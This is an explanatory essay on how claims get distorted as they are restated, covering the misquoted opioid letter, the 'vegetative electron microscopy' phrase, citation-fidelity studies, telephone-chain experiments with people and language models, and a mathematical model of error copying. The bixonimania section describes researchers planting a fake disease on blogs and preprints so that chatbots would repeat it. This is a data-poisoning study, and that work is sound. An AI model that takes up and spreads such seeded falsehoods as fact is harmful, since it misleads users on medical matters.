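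Some articles misstated the letter as well as omitting details. The Association of Health Care Journalists quotes a 1998 article that described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction", although the letter reports four cases. A 1994 article assumed that the patients had cancer, which the letter does not mention. As late as 2014, researchers writing about morphine for cancer patients called the letter a "study" and correctly gave its figure of four in 11,882, but concluded that medical opioid addiction was very rare in general. Correct figures like these can make a faulty restatement look carefully sourced.

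Leung and colleagues compared each article only with the letter, so their counts measure how often restatements went wrong but don't separate new mistakes from copied ones. A claim network of the same 608 articles would help separate them. If an author cited both the letter and a review that had left out the hospital setting, the review would be a likely source of the error. Until 2010 the full letter was available only in printed copies of the journal, which gave authors one more reason to rely on someone else's description.

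Accidental changes are better evidence of copying than a missing detail, because two writers are less likely to make the same change independently. Business Insider's *This one-paragraph letter may have launched the opioid epidemic* includes a transcription of the letter in which the four addicted patients "had a history of addiction", the reverse of the original. California Healthline's *How One Letter To The Editor Helped Shape The Course*, a digest of a Los Angeles Times story, gives the number of patients as 11,822 instead of 11,882. A writer who repeats 11,822 probably never checked the letter, although a writer who gives the correct number may also have copied it from another article.

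The spread of the letter is much better documented than its effect on doctors. Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. They found that citations rose considerably after the painkiller OxyContin came onto the market in 1995. But marketing may have increased both prescriptions and citations, so the timing doesn't show that the citations affected prescribing. In 2007 the drug's manufacturer and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading doctors, regulators and patients about addiction. In *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, Becker and Fiellin (2017) think the letter alone is unlikely to have had a profound effect on care, and treat it as one example of how drug companies and others exercised influence.

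### Where "vegetative electron microscopy" came from

The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" turned up in scientific papers and in the output of language models. Claim networks can't trace its origin, because authors cite sources for findings but rarely for the name of a microscopy technique. Investigators had to reconstruct its history in other ways.

According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a pseudonymous Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater and pointed it out in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss published papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, then searched Google Scholar and found several more papers containing the phrase, most with authors from Iran. Magazinov also found a possible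 origin in a two-column article from 1959. The word "vegetative" is in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, and software that reads straight across the page would join them.

Snoswell and colleagues report that Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase by April 2025. Besides the document-scanning error, they describe a probable mistranslation of the Farsi word for "scanning" in the two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique, so a translator would have had many opportunities to make the mistake.

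There is good evidence that language models learned the phrase, though this doesn't show that they put it into the papers. When Snoswell and colleagues gave GPT-3 passages from the original papers, it consistently supplied the phrase, unlike the older GPT-2 and BERT. In a test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations were all the nonsense phrase. These models were continuing text without searching the web, so they must have picked up the association in training.

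It is less certain where the models picked it up. Snoswell and colleagues settled on Common Crawl by comparing what is known about the models' training data. GPT-3's training data included Common Crawl, while GPT-2's and BERT's did not. But GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more rare text. Its developers also added collections of books. Because of these differences, the comparison can suggest that Common Crawl is the most likely source but can't rule out the others. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1044* lists Common Crawl only as a possible source.

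Direct confirmation would require finding the faulty scan in the corpus that trained the model. OpenAI has not released that corpus, and a page's presence in Common Crawl isn't enough, because developers filter the collection before training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar search of FineWeb, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl, for pages from a maze of machine-generated nonsense built to trap crawlers. Two of the crawls searched had captured 36 maze pages, but only one was among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. Its time stamp matched the Common Crawl copy to the second, confirming that both came from the same visit. A real journal article with one misread line would probably pass the filters more easily than a page of nonsense.

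Translation errors and paper mills might explain why the phrase appeared in published papers, even without language models. Paper mills are businesses that produce dubious papers and sell places on the author list. They often reuse text, so one bad translation could reappear in many papers. If language models had been the main cause, the phrase should have appeared wherever researchers used them, and mostly after ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. If translation and paper mills were responsible, it should have appeared earlier, mainly in papers by Farsi speakers, in place of "scanning".

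Most of the evidence fits an origin in translation and paper mills. The 2017 and 2019 papers came out before GPT-3 existed. The wastewater paper was already in print when the chemist commented on it in November 2022, and it matched a Farsi advertisement, posted on the messaging service Telegram, that offered authorship. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024, citing compromised peer review and other problems across a group of articles. The publisher MDPI corrected another paper by changing "vegetative" to "scanning", the word that the translation error replaces. This is only weak evidence of a translation error, because a language model that had learned the phrase could also write it where "scanning" belongs.

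Paper mills were also publishing strange wording before ChatGPT. *Tortured phrases* (2021) collects examples such as "information distribution center" for "data warehouse", from an article published online in November 2020. *Tortured phrases* also includes a passage that scored 98.6% on a detector of GPT-written text, so it is not always possible to separate paper mills from language models. Magazinov suggests that a model may have picked up the phrase from the 1959 scan and written it into a text, which a network of fraudsters then copied from paper to paper.

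Snoswell and colleagues note that the phrase became more common in the 2020s, which fits either explanation. Their tests also used passages likely to prompt the phrase. A stronger test would have models write descriptions of ordinary microscope work, or translate the correct Farsi term, and count how often "vegetative" appeared. If it almost never did, models would be an unlikely source of the phrase in the papers. For now, there is good evidence that models learned the phrase, but no use of it in a published paper can be traced to a model.

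An error can also survive even when someone notices it. Elsevier at first defended the phrase's use in a 2024 paper on agricultural waste. The journal's editor-in-chief accepted it as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

### Bixonimania, a planted error

Almira Osmanovic Thunström and colleagues made sure they knew where the false claim came from by creating it themselves. They invented the word bixonimania, so any page or answer that uses it must trace back to them, even if indirectly.

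Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the team spread its early-2024 posts across blogs and preprints to make the disease look credible to an AI system. The team gave the preprints' lead author a job at an invented university in an invented city, and a name that translates roughly as "lying loser". The methods section described 50 made-up patients, and the funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation. Osmanovic Thunström thought that something would filter out the preprints and that the blogs mentioned the word too rarely for chatbots to pick it up. Osmanovic Thunström was surprised when the chatbots picked up both.

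By April 2024, three chatbots were treating the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine repeats their answers from a report by Chris Stokel-Walker, which Nature published in April 2026:

| Chatbot | What it answered in April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" |
| Google Gemini | Gave too much blue light as the cause |
| ChatGPT | Told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it |

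Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and others from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. The second kind is better evidence that the tracer had spread, because asking "What is bixonimania?" supplies the word, and a chatbot may go along with the idea that the disease exists. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen.

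Three researchers at the Maharishi Markandeshwar Institute of Medical Sciences and Research in India then cited the preprints as genuine in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal, according to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*. They described bixonimania as an emerging condition that affects the colour of the skin around the eyes. Cureus retracted their paper in March 2026, roughly two years after the first posts.

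The bixonimania error began in the sources rather than in a summary. The blog posts presented a false disease as real, so a chatbot that repeated them was restating its source correctly. The exception would be an answer that drew on the preprint whose authors admitted making everything up but left out that admission, which would badly mislead a reader about the source. The recorded answers don't show which page each chatbot used, so nobody can say whether this happened.

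A planted disease also spreads much more easily than most real errors, because no other pages contradict it at first. The experiment shows that false claims can move from a few web pages to chatbots and then to a journal, but not how often ordinary misreadings do.

### Telling retrieval from training

When a chatbot repeats an error, it may have found a faulty page through search or learned the error in training. A link to the faulty page doesn't show which happened, since a model can write an answer from what it learned in training and cite a page that happens to agree.

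Researchers can separate the two by changing one condition at a time. They ask the same question with web search on and off. They also ask it of a model whose training data ended before the error appeared and of one trained on later data.

| Model | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| Trained before the error appeared | Coincidence, or a hint in the question | Retrieval |
| Trained after the error appeared | Probably training | Training, retrieval or both |

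For example, suppose researchers ask each question 100 times, because a model's wording is partly random and a single answer could easily mislead. The older model repeats the error in 0 answers with search off and 60 with search on. The newer model repeats it in 20 and 65. The older model's 60 answers show that retrieval can spread the error without any training. The newer model's 20 answers with search off suggest that it has also learned the error.

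The older model, run with search off, shows how often the error arises without copying. This baseline is essential for overgeneralisations. A model never trained on a faulty restatement of the study might still write "the drug eases pain" because many true sentences have that form. If the older model writes the sentence as often as the newer one, there is no sign that the newer model learned it from the faulty pages.

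Several practical details can spoil the comparison. The question should describe the subject without using the faulty words. Consumer apps may search the web without making it obvious, so running the model through a developer interface with search disabled is safer. Developers usually publish a cutoff date for the training data, but they sometimes add newer text in later rounds of training. Ideally the two models would differ only in their data, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 also differ greatly in size.

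Bixonimania is the best of the four cases for this test, because the word is distinctive and did not exist before the team invented it. A model whose training data ended in 2023 can't have learned it. If such a model names the disease only when search is on, the answer must come from retrieval. The chatbots' answers from April 2024 don't include a comparison with search on and off, and Osmanovic Thunström acknowledges that current systems use live information from the internet as well as training data. Since Nature's report, many pages have described the disease as a hoax, and a model may have learned the word from them. Researchers testing newer models should count only answers that treat the disease as real.

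For "vegetative electron microscopy", the half of the test with search turned off has already been done. GPT-3 produced the phrase without searching, so retrieval can't explain it. The comparison with older models is weaker evidence, partly because the scanned articles date from the 1950s but it isn't clear when the faulty digital text first appeared online. New models also learn the phrase from news stories about it.

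The amyloid claim and the misquoted letter don't allow the full test. Both had circulated in journals for years before modern language models existed, so no model predates either error. Researchers could still switch search on and off to see whether it makes an answer worse, but they could not tell which of the hundreds of faulty articles a model had learned from. The misprint of 11,822 patients may be an exception, because it dates from 2017 and is unusual enough to recognise. But a model that gave the number with search switched off might have got one digit wrong by chance rather than learned the misprint.

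## Measuring how a claim changes when it is restated from a restatement

The misquoted letter about opioids shows how badly a claim can be distorted, but one case can't show how much claims usually change when writers rely on someone else's restatement. To measure this, researchers have compared millions of citations with the cited papers, and have had people and language models restate texts in chains, with each restatement based on the one before.

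### Scoring 13 million citations

Citation fidelity is how closely a citing sentence matches what the cited work says. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, measured it for about 13 million pairs of sentences, starting from about 42 million English-language papers with full text. They limited the citing sentences to background sentences that end with a reference to a single work, and the cited papers' sentences to those that a classifier identified as results or conclusions, about 30% of the text.

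Another model then scored each pair from 1 (completely different information) to 5 (completely the same information). In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) had developed this measure from human ratings and found the task challenging even for the best models of the time. Most of the citation pairs scored around 3.5.

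Authors usually cite a whole paper, so a checker can't know which of its sentences they had in mind. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each citing sentence with every result and conclusion in the cited paper and kept the highest score. If the author meant a finding that scores 2.5, but another sentence in the paper scores 3.8, the recorded score is 3.8. The recorded score is therefore an upper bound on fidelity to the intended sentence, as long as the classifier didn't discard that sentence.

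The score can also miss changes that matter. In one cited paper, exposing a fetus to music and its mother's speech "is associated with" fewer autistic-like behaviours, but in the citing sentence the same exposure "might prevent" traits of autism. A parent could read the two very differently, yet the pair scored 4.1, and Chen and colleagues give it as an example of high fidelity. They acknowledge that the score combines topic, generality and accuracy, and that a low score is not the same as a miscitation.

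Fidelity was higher when authors cited their own work, recent papers, open-access papers or papers in their own field. This fits the idea that people describe a source better when they know it well. But the differences were small, and the factors in the analysis together explained only about 5% of the variation in scores.

### The telephone effect in citations

Chen and colleagues then looked for a "telephone effect", named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. They ran a quasi-experiment, which compares groups formed without random assignment, on about 50,000 pairs of papers matched by year and field. Both papers in each pair cited the same claim from the same original, but one also cited an intermediary, a paper that itself cites the original. Fidelity to the original was 0.06 points lower in the papers that also cited an intermediary.

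The difference of 0.06 is small. It is 1.5% of the scale's four-point range and less than a quarter of the typical scatter left in the scores after accounting for field, year and other factors. Biology papers scored about 0.25 points higher than physics papers, a difference about four times as large. But 0.06 is twice the gap between citations within a field and citations across fields.

With 50,000 pairs, the average drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from very different patterns. A full-point loss in six of every hundred sentences would be worrying, while a change of a word or two in every sentence would hardly matter.

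Papers matched by year and field can still differ in other ways. An author who cites both a drug trial and a follow-up study may be writing about the follow-up's question and may reasonably describe the trial from that angle. The two groups may also contain different mixes of article types. Reviews scored about 0.05 points higher than conference papers, so an uneven mix could create or hide part of the gap.

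As in Greenberg's network, the citations don't show what anyone read. If some authors took the claim from an intermediary but cited only the original, the measured effect would be smaller than the real one.

Later papers were also more faithful when the intermediary was more faithful. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that low fidelity passes from one paper to the next. However, a complicated finding is hard to describe accurately, so both papers could misstate it even if neither author had read the other. A better test would compare papers that cite the same original through different intermediaries, some faithful and some not.

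### People summarising summaries

Experiments avoid some of these problems by controlling which text each writer sees. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019), online workers shortened 16 medical abstracts in stages, from about 2,000 characters to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and finally 64. After the first stage, each worker saw only the previous summary. Other workers summarised the original abstract directly to each length. Any short summary loses information, so the difference between the two groups shows the effect of working from a restatement.

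Chained summaries stated the abstract's conclusion correctly about 25 percentage points less often than direct summaries of the same length. One abstract linked coffee to a lower risk of death after the researchers accounted for smoking, but the last summary in one chain contradicted that conclusion.

Relative to direct summaries, the chains were more likely to lose a study's conclusions than details about its participants. At 64 characters, participant details made up 29% of the facts that the chains fully preserved, compared with 14% in the direct summaries. Conclusions made up 4% in the chains and 13% in the direct summaries.

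A good intermediate summary could also help. Workers who started from the best summary of the previous round preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as workers who read the original abstract. They did worse on the conclusion and the main treatment, which are often what readers most want to know.

### Language models restating their own output

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. In one chain through Thai, a news story was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds, it was about a bus fined over a fallen rock. After 100, it was about a small car that received compensation because a rock had hit it and caused an explosion.

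Translation chains through French, German and Dutch lost accuracy much more slowly than chains through Thai. Accuracy fell most when two models shared the work and each round passed through four languages. After ten rounds, or 50 translations, the original text supported only about 5% of the claims in the resulting text. Accuracy also fell when models repeatedly rephrased news stories in English.

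Randomness in word choice had a large effect on accuracy. With almost no randomness, translation through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilised, while at the highest setting tested, accuracy kept falling. Stricter translation prompts also preserved more of the original.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect of instructions on style in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They ran 50-step chains with six models, starting from 20 texts. The texts were drawn less strongly towards a common style when the models had to rephrase them than when they could continue them or take inspiration from them.

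Mohamed and colleagues used small models, with 7 to 9 billion weights, and stronger ones can do much better. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested models on passing along invented work instructions that each contained 12 facts. After six steps, DeepSeek-v4-flash had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in each of five message formats. When told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word, it kept all the facts. A model with 1.5 billion weights kept 61% to 82%, depending on the format.

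People who ask for a summary usually don't want every fact. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to pass on only "the important parts" of a 195-word story about library renovations. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each. On average, fewer than nine of 26 tracked details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The town's name always survived, but percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared quickly.

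The final texts were only about 50 words long, so much of the loss may be due to shortening. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used direct summaries as a comparison, but Ghafouri and Ferrara had no similar comparison. If a single 50-word summary would have dropped the same details, the other 99 steps did little additional harm.

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) also found a loss of fine detail. After a model rephrased medical notes five times, other models trained on them could still predict hospital readmissions about as well as before, but were worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on small clinical details.

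Stronger models can still damage a text when the task is harder than passing it on. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make complex edits and then reverse them, such as splitting an accounting ledger into categories and merging it again. After 20 edits, three of the strongest models available in early 2026 had lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The models were editing, so 25% is not an estimate for summaries.

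Most of the damage in the editing test came from a few failures that each lowered the score by at least 10 percentage points, while other rounds were almost perfect. Averaging can therefore make the damage look gradual even when a text stays intact for several steps and then changes suddenly. The new-error rate, M, fits this pattern because it represents errors as occasional events.

### Random drift and drift in one direction

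Repeated restating can change a claim in two ways. In random drift, chains that start from the same text go wrong in different ways. In directional drift, they tend to change in the same way. A single chain can't distinguish the two, so researchers need to run many chains from each text. For the invented drug study, three chains might end like this:

| Chain | Random drift | Directional drift |
|---|---|---|
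| 1 | "The drug eased pain in 14 hospital patients" | "The drug eases pain" |
| 2 | "The drug eased fever in 40 hospital patients" | "The drug relieves pain" |
| 3 | "The drug eased pain in 40 nursing-home patients" | "The drug is effective for pain" |

The rock and the explosion in the lorry story look like random drift. The effect of randomness settings supports that view, and so does *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), in which models rephrased single sentences 50 times. When a model always chose the most likely next word, its output usually fell into a short loop. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When word choice was partly random, the models kept producing new versions. Removing the randomness can therefore stop a text from drifting, but the model will keep repeating any error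 in the loop.

Perez and colleagues measured directional drift with what they call attractors, the values towards which texts move regardless of where they start. They fitted a straight line to the results of many chains:

final value = I + s × starting value

The attractor lies at I ÷ (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. Suppose that, for text length, I is 400 characters and s is 0.2. The attractor is then at 500 characters, with a strength of 0.8. A text of 1,000 characters would shrink to 600 by the end of the chain, and one of 300 would grow to 460. If s were 1, the starting length would keep its full influence and there would be no attractor.

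Perez and colleagues found attractors for every combination of model, task and text property they tested. The attractors were strongest for toxicity, and rude texts quickly became polite. Some models made texts shorter and others made them longer. These results are good evidence of directional drift in style, but Perez and colleagues did not measure whether the facts stayed correct.

Ghafouri and Ferrara found that repeatedly restating a text moves how confident it sounds toward a middle level. They wrote ten passages with the same facts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, the passages started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4. The cautious passages became more confident and the overconfident ones less so. They ran 100 chains of restatements for each passage, enough to show clearly that the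 drift was not random.

A cautiously worded research finding would therefore probably sound more certain after being restated. The library story also suggests this, because its hedges typically disappeared after one restatement. But that result depends on two phrases in one article, "likely to increase" and "acknowledged concerns".

There is less evidence that repeated restating makes claims broader. Peters and Chin-Yee found that single summaries tend to broaden claims, but none of the language-model chain studies described here tested whether summaries stopped mentioning the population studied over successive steps. A direct test would run many chains from abstracts that name a population and compare the final summaries with summaries of the same length written from the original abstracts.

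Even random omissions could make claims broader over time, because they are hard to reverse. Someone who has read only "the drug eases pain" can't know that the study involved 40 hospital patients without going back to it. If each restatement had a 10% chance of dropping that detail, and nobody consulted the study, 47% of chains of restatements would have lost it after six steps.

A model can pass on an error as reliably as a fact when nothing in the text it receives reveals the mistake. Zeng replaced one person's name with a false one after the third step of chains run by the small model. Depending on the message format, the false name survived three more steps in 83% to 100% of chains, about as often as the true name survived in unaltered chains. Nothing else in the message could have exposed the false name, so the test can't give a general repair rate, c.

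## Modelling how errors are copied

The chain experiments follow one text at a time. On the web, thousands of writers and systems may restate the same claim, some from the original and others from one another. A simple model of copying, taken from a study of misprints in physicists' reference lists, estimates what share of those restatements ends up wrong.

### Misprints in 4,301 citations

Two people who mistype a reference independently will rarely make the same mistake, so Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, treat a repeated misprint as a sign of copying. In late 2002, they looked up the citations to a famous 1973 physics paper in a citation database. Of the 4,301 citations, 196 had a misprint in the volume, page number or year. There were only 45 distinct misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

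Let T be the total number of misprinted citations and D the number of distinct misprints. T − D authors repeated a misprint that already existed, so they copied it. The other D authors may have worked from the original paper, and Simkin and Roychowdhury give them the benefit of the doubt. The source-reading rate is then

R ≈ D ÷ T = 45 ÷ 196 = 0.23

People who copy a reference can also mistype it, so some of those 45 authors probably copied too. Allowing for this hardly changes the result. Later authors repeated each misprint 3.4 times on average (151 ÷ 45). If authors copy correct references as readily as misprinted ones, each reference taken from the original also led to about 3.4 copies. Authors therefore consulted the original for one in every 4.4 citations, or 23% again.

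A small correction remains. Someone who copies a reference and adds a new misprint looks like an independent author, which hides some of the copying. With N for the total number of citations, the refined estimate is

R = (D ÷ T) × (N − T) ÷ (N − D) = (45 ÷ 196) × (4,105 ÷ 4,256) = 0.22

Simkin and Roychowdhury applied this formula to twelve well-known physics papers and got values from 11% to 58%. Most of the papers had fewer than 80 misprints, so chance strongly affects each estimate. In simulations, a single rate of 20% was consistent with all twelve papers.

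### Does copying a reference mean not reading the paper?

Muir (2002), in *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters*, wrote in New Scientist that most scientists "do not bother to read the original". CITP's *Sloppy Science*, a post on a Princeton University blog, calls this a fallacy. Its author had often read a paper one day and looked up its bibliographic details elsewhere on another. A misprint picked up that way does not show whether the citing author read the paper.

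Simkin and Roychowdhury considered this objection in their original article, *Read before you cite!* They argue that before the internet, copying a reference from someone else's list took about as much effort as copying it from the paper itself. Anyone who followed a wrong page number to the library would probably have noticed the mistake. But they define a "reader" loosely, as someone who consulted at least one trusted source for the reference, such as the paper or a well-used database. Their R therefore measures where authors got the reference, and they later accepted that copying can't rigorously prove that someone didn't read the paper.

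The database itself introduced some of the misprints, which made citing authors look more careless than they were. Stegmann (2002), a medical librarian's post to a mailing list, discusses the misprint that appeared 78 times, page 118 instead of 1181. Stegmann could open five of the citing papers, and three of them gave the correct page. Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 supposedly misprinted citations in the original articles and found that 16 were correct.

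Authors also copy from themselves. Liang and Zhong (2023), in *Dissemination network of referencing errors*, examined references to the two most cited papers, both on laboratory methods for studying proteins. They concentrated on references with both the volume and the page wrong, because two people are very unlikely to make the same double mistake by chance. Thirteen papers published between 1999 and 2007 shared one such error and had at least one author in common. That author may well have read the original once and reused an old reference list. In the physics data, allowing for repeats by the same authors raises the estimate of R from 23% to 29%.

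The counts in Liang and Zhong also show how much D ÷ T can vary between papers. For the most cited paper, by Lowry and colleagues, the ratio is 0.39 (649 distinct errors out of 1,678 in total). For the second most cited, by Laemmli, it is 0.03 (559 out of 16,622). Laemmli's paper had about 224,000 citations at the time, and the copying model would on average produce fewer than 7,000 faulty citations even if nobody consulted the original. An early misprint that spread widely by chance could explain the excess, but so could errors in the database.

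R has no agreed value. *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a newsletter item from the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), reports that a physicist who had studied citation statistics thought a value of 50% was more likely than one of 20%. Researchers also disagree about how much of a source they should read before citing it. The question came up again in 2026, when the preprint server arXiv announced a ban for authors who cite papers that don't exist. *Don't cite sources you haven't read* (2026) argues that an author or a co-author should at least have looked through every source. 4gravitons' *Should You Read What You Cite?* (2026) argues that the answer depends on the field and on what the citation is for.

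Whether a writer passes on a summary error depends on where their wording came from. A blogger who has read a study of 40 hospital patients still passes on the error if they copy "the drug eases pain" from someone else's post. Page numbers are only indirect evidence of where wording came from, since an author can copy a page number but describe the findings from memory.

Two older studies that Simkin and Roychowdhury discuss come closer, because they tracked errors in wording. Hoerman and Nowicke found seven papers that quoted a passage from a book by Ortega and also cited an article that had misquoted the same passage in three places. Six of the seven repeated all three errors. Broadus tracked a title that a well-known book had misquoted, and found that only 34 of 148 later papers (23%) repeated the mistake. The 23% is a minimum for copying, since some of the other authors may have copied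 the title from a source that had it right.

### The long-run share of faulty restatements

In Simkin and Roychowdhury's model, each new author finds the claim in an existing citation chosen at random. The author goes to the original with probability R and otherwise copies what the citation says. Either way, the author introduces a new error with probability M.

Suppose that after many restatements a share f of them is faulty, and that this share has stopped changing. The next restatement can then be faulty in two ways:

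- The writer introduces a new error. The probability is M.
- The writer introduces no new error (1 − M), copies instead of going to the original (1 − R), and happens to copy a faulty restatement (f). The probability is (1 − M)(1 − R)f.

If the share is stable, the next restatement must be faulty with probability f, so

f = M + (1 − M)(1 − R)f

Moving the terms with f to one side gives

f × [1 − (1 − M)(1 − R)] = M

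The expression in square brackets multiplies out to R + M − RM, and therefore

f = M ÷ (R + M − RM)

For the physics paper, M is D ÷ N, or about 1%, and f is T ÷ N, or 4.6%. Solving the formula for R with these values gives the refined estimate of 0.22.

When M is much smaller than R, the long-run share is roughly M ÷ R. With a source-reading rate of 20% and a 1% rate of new errors, almost 5% of all restatements end up wrong. Copying makes a larger relative difference when writers rarely make new errors. If everyone reads the original (R = 1), f equals M.

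### Why a few errors get most of the copies

The model also predicts how often each error recurs. Let n(K) be the number of different errors that have appeared exactly K times so far, and let α = (1 − R)(1 − M) be the probability that a new restatement is an exact copy of an earlier one. An error that has appeared K times has a K/N chance of being the one the next writer copies, so common errors are likely to become more common.

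With each new restatement, n(K) goes up if the writer copies an error that has appeared K − 1 times, and goes down if the writer copies one that has appeared K times. For K above 1, the expected change is

change in n(K) = α × [(K − 1) × n(K − 1) − K × n(K)] ÷ N

In the long run each n(K) grows in proportion to N, so the change per restatement must equal n(K) ÷ N. Substituting this and rearranging gives the ratio between neighbouring values:

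n(K + 1) ÷ n(K) = K ÷ (K + 1 + 1/α)

For large K the ratio is close to 1 − (1 + 1/α) ÷ K. A quantity that shrinks in this way follows a power law:

n(K) is proportional to 1 ÷ K^γ, with γ = 1 + 1/α

If M is 0.11 and R is 0.2, α is about 0.71 and γ is about 2.4. About 58% of the distinct errors then appear only once, while a handful appear hundreds of times. Errors that appear 200 times are about a fifth as common as errors that appear 100 times. The physics misprints were similarly uneven, and one of them accounted for 78 of the 196 appearances.

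Luck and timing determine which errors become common. With the same values, an error made in the 10th restatement would have appeared about 27 times on average by the 1,000th, while one made in the 500th would have appeared fewer than two times, so the timing of a correction also matters.

The same pattern appears outside physics. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) followed 4,087 messages that Facebook users had copied and pasted from one another, in more than 460 million posts. For one message about the cost of health care, 11% of copies contained a new change and the rest were exact. For 121 of the 123 messages with the most versions, the popularity of the versions followed a power law with an exponent near 2, as the model predicts when few people change the text. Adamic and colleagues caution that many other processes can produce power laws.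 As a second test, they compared each message's rate of change with how unequal its versions were in popularity, and most messages fell close to the model's predictions.

### Adding repair and putting in numbers

In Simkin and Roychowdhury's model, nobody who copies a faulty reference ever corrects it. The repair rate, c, is easy to add, although the extension below is not part of their work and has no data behind it. An error then survives copying with probability 1 − c, and the formula becomes

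f = M ÷ [1 − (1 − M)(1 − R)(1 − c)]

The share also takes time to build up, because the first text in the network, the original, is correct. Simkin and Roychowdhury derive the share after N restatements as approximately

f × (1 − 1 ÷ N^x), with x = R + M − RM

With repair, x is the whole expression in square brackets.

As an illustration, M can be set to 0.11, the share of claims in Google's AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues found to be unsupported. Unsupported claims aren't necessarily false, and the figure covers only search answers, not everyone who restates a claim. The value R = 0.2 comes from physicists' references. The results therefore show how the model behaves and don't predict how much of the web is wrong.

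| Case | M | R | c | Long-run faulty share | Share after 1,000 restatements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0 | 38% | 33% |
| Fewer writers use the original | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0 | 71% | 47% |
| More writers use the original | 0.11 | 0.4 | 0 | 24% | 23% |
| Half as many new errors | 0.055 | 0.2 | 0 | 23% | 18% |
| Some copiers repair errors | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 22% | 21% |

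At the starting values, copying raises the share of faulty restatements from 11% to 38%. The share falls to between 22% and 24% if writers either use the original twice as often, make half as many new errors, or repair three in ten of the errors they copy.

Even if every writer used the original, or every copier repaired every error, 11% of restatements would still be wrong, because writers introduce new errors at that rate. Getting the share below 11% would require a lower M.

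The last column matters because few claims have thousands of restatements. With the starting values, 1,000^0.288 is about 7.3, so after 1,000 restatements the share of faulty restatements has reached 38% × (1 − 1 ÷ 7.3), or about 33%. Errors take longer to accumulate when writers use the original less often. When R is 0.05, fewer than half of the restatements are faulty after 1,000, and the share is still well below its long-run level after a million. An early measurement can therefore find few errors even when the long-run share is high.

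### Do writers choose evenly what to copy?

The model assumes that a writer is equally likely to copy any existing restatement. But readers of search results mostly see the top few pages, and citations are just as concentrated in a few papers. Copying alone can produce this concentration. Simkin and Roychowdhury simulated scientists who pick five random papers, cite them, and copy 14% of their references. Under these rules, about 44 of 18,500 papers should collect 500 or more citations, which matches the number in a real physics journal.

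Language models also tend to name popular works. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without web access for references. The real works they named had a median of between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which models guessed which works researchers had cited at particular points in machine-learning papers. The real works among their guesses had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the works the researchers had chosen.

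Uneven copying doesn't necessarily change the average share of errors, but it makes the outcome for any one claim much less predictable. In an extreme case, everyone who copies uses the same top-ranked page. With M at 0.11 and R at 0.2, the faulty share will be 11% if that page is right, but 82% if it is wrong, because the 80% of writers who copy will nearly all repeat the error or add one of their own. An average over many claims would hide this split.

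### Are errors independent?

Simkin and Roychowdhury could treat repeated misprints as copies because people rarely made the same misprint independently. Their critics pointed out that some misprints, such as a dropped digit, are more likely than others. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that a typical reference has more than fifty likely misprints. If each had a 1 in 50 chance, coincidence would explain about four of the 78 identical misprints.

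This defence fails for machine summaries, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing would have produced a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, as did accurate models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

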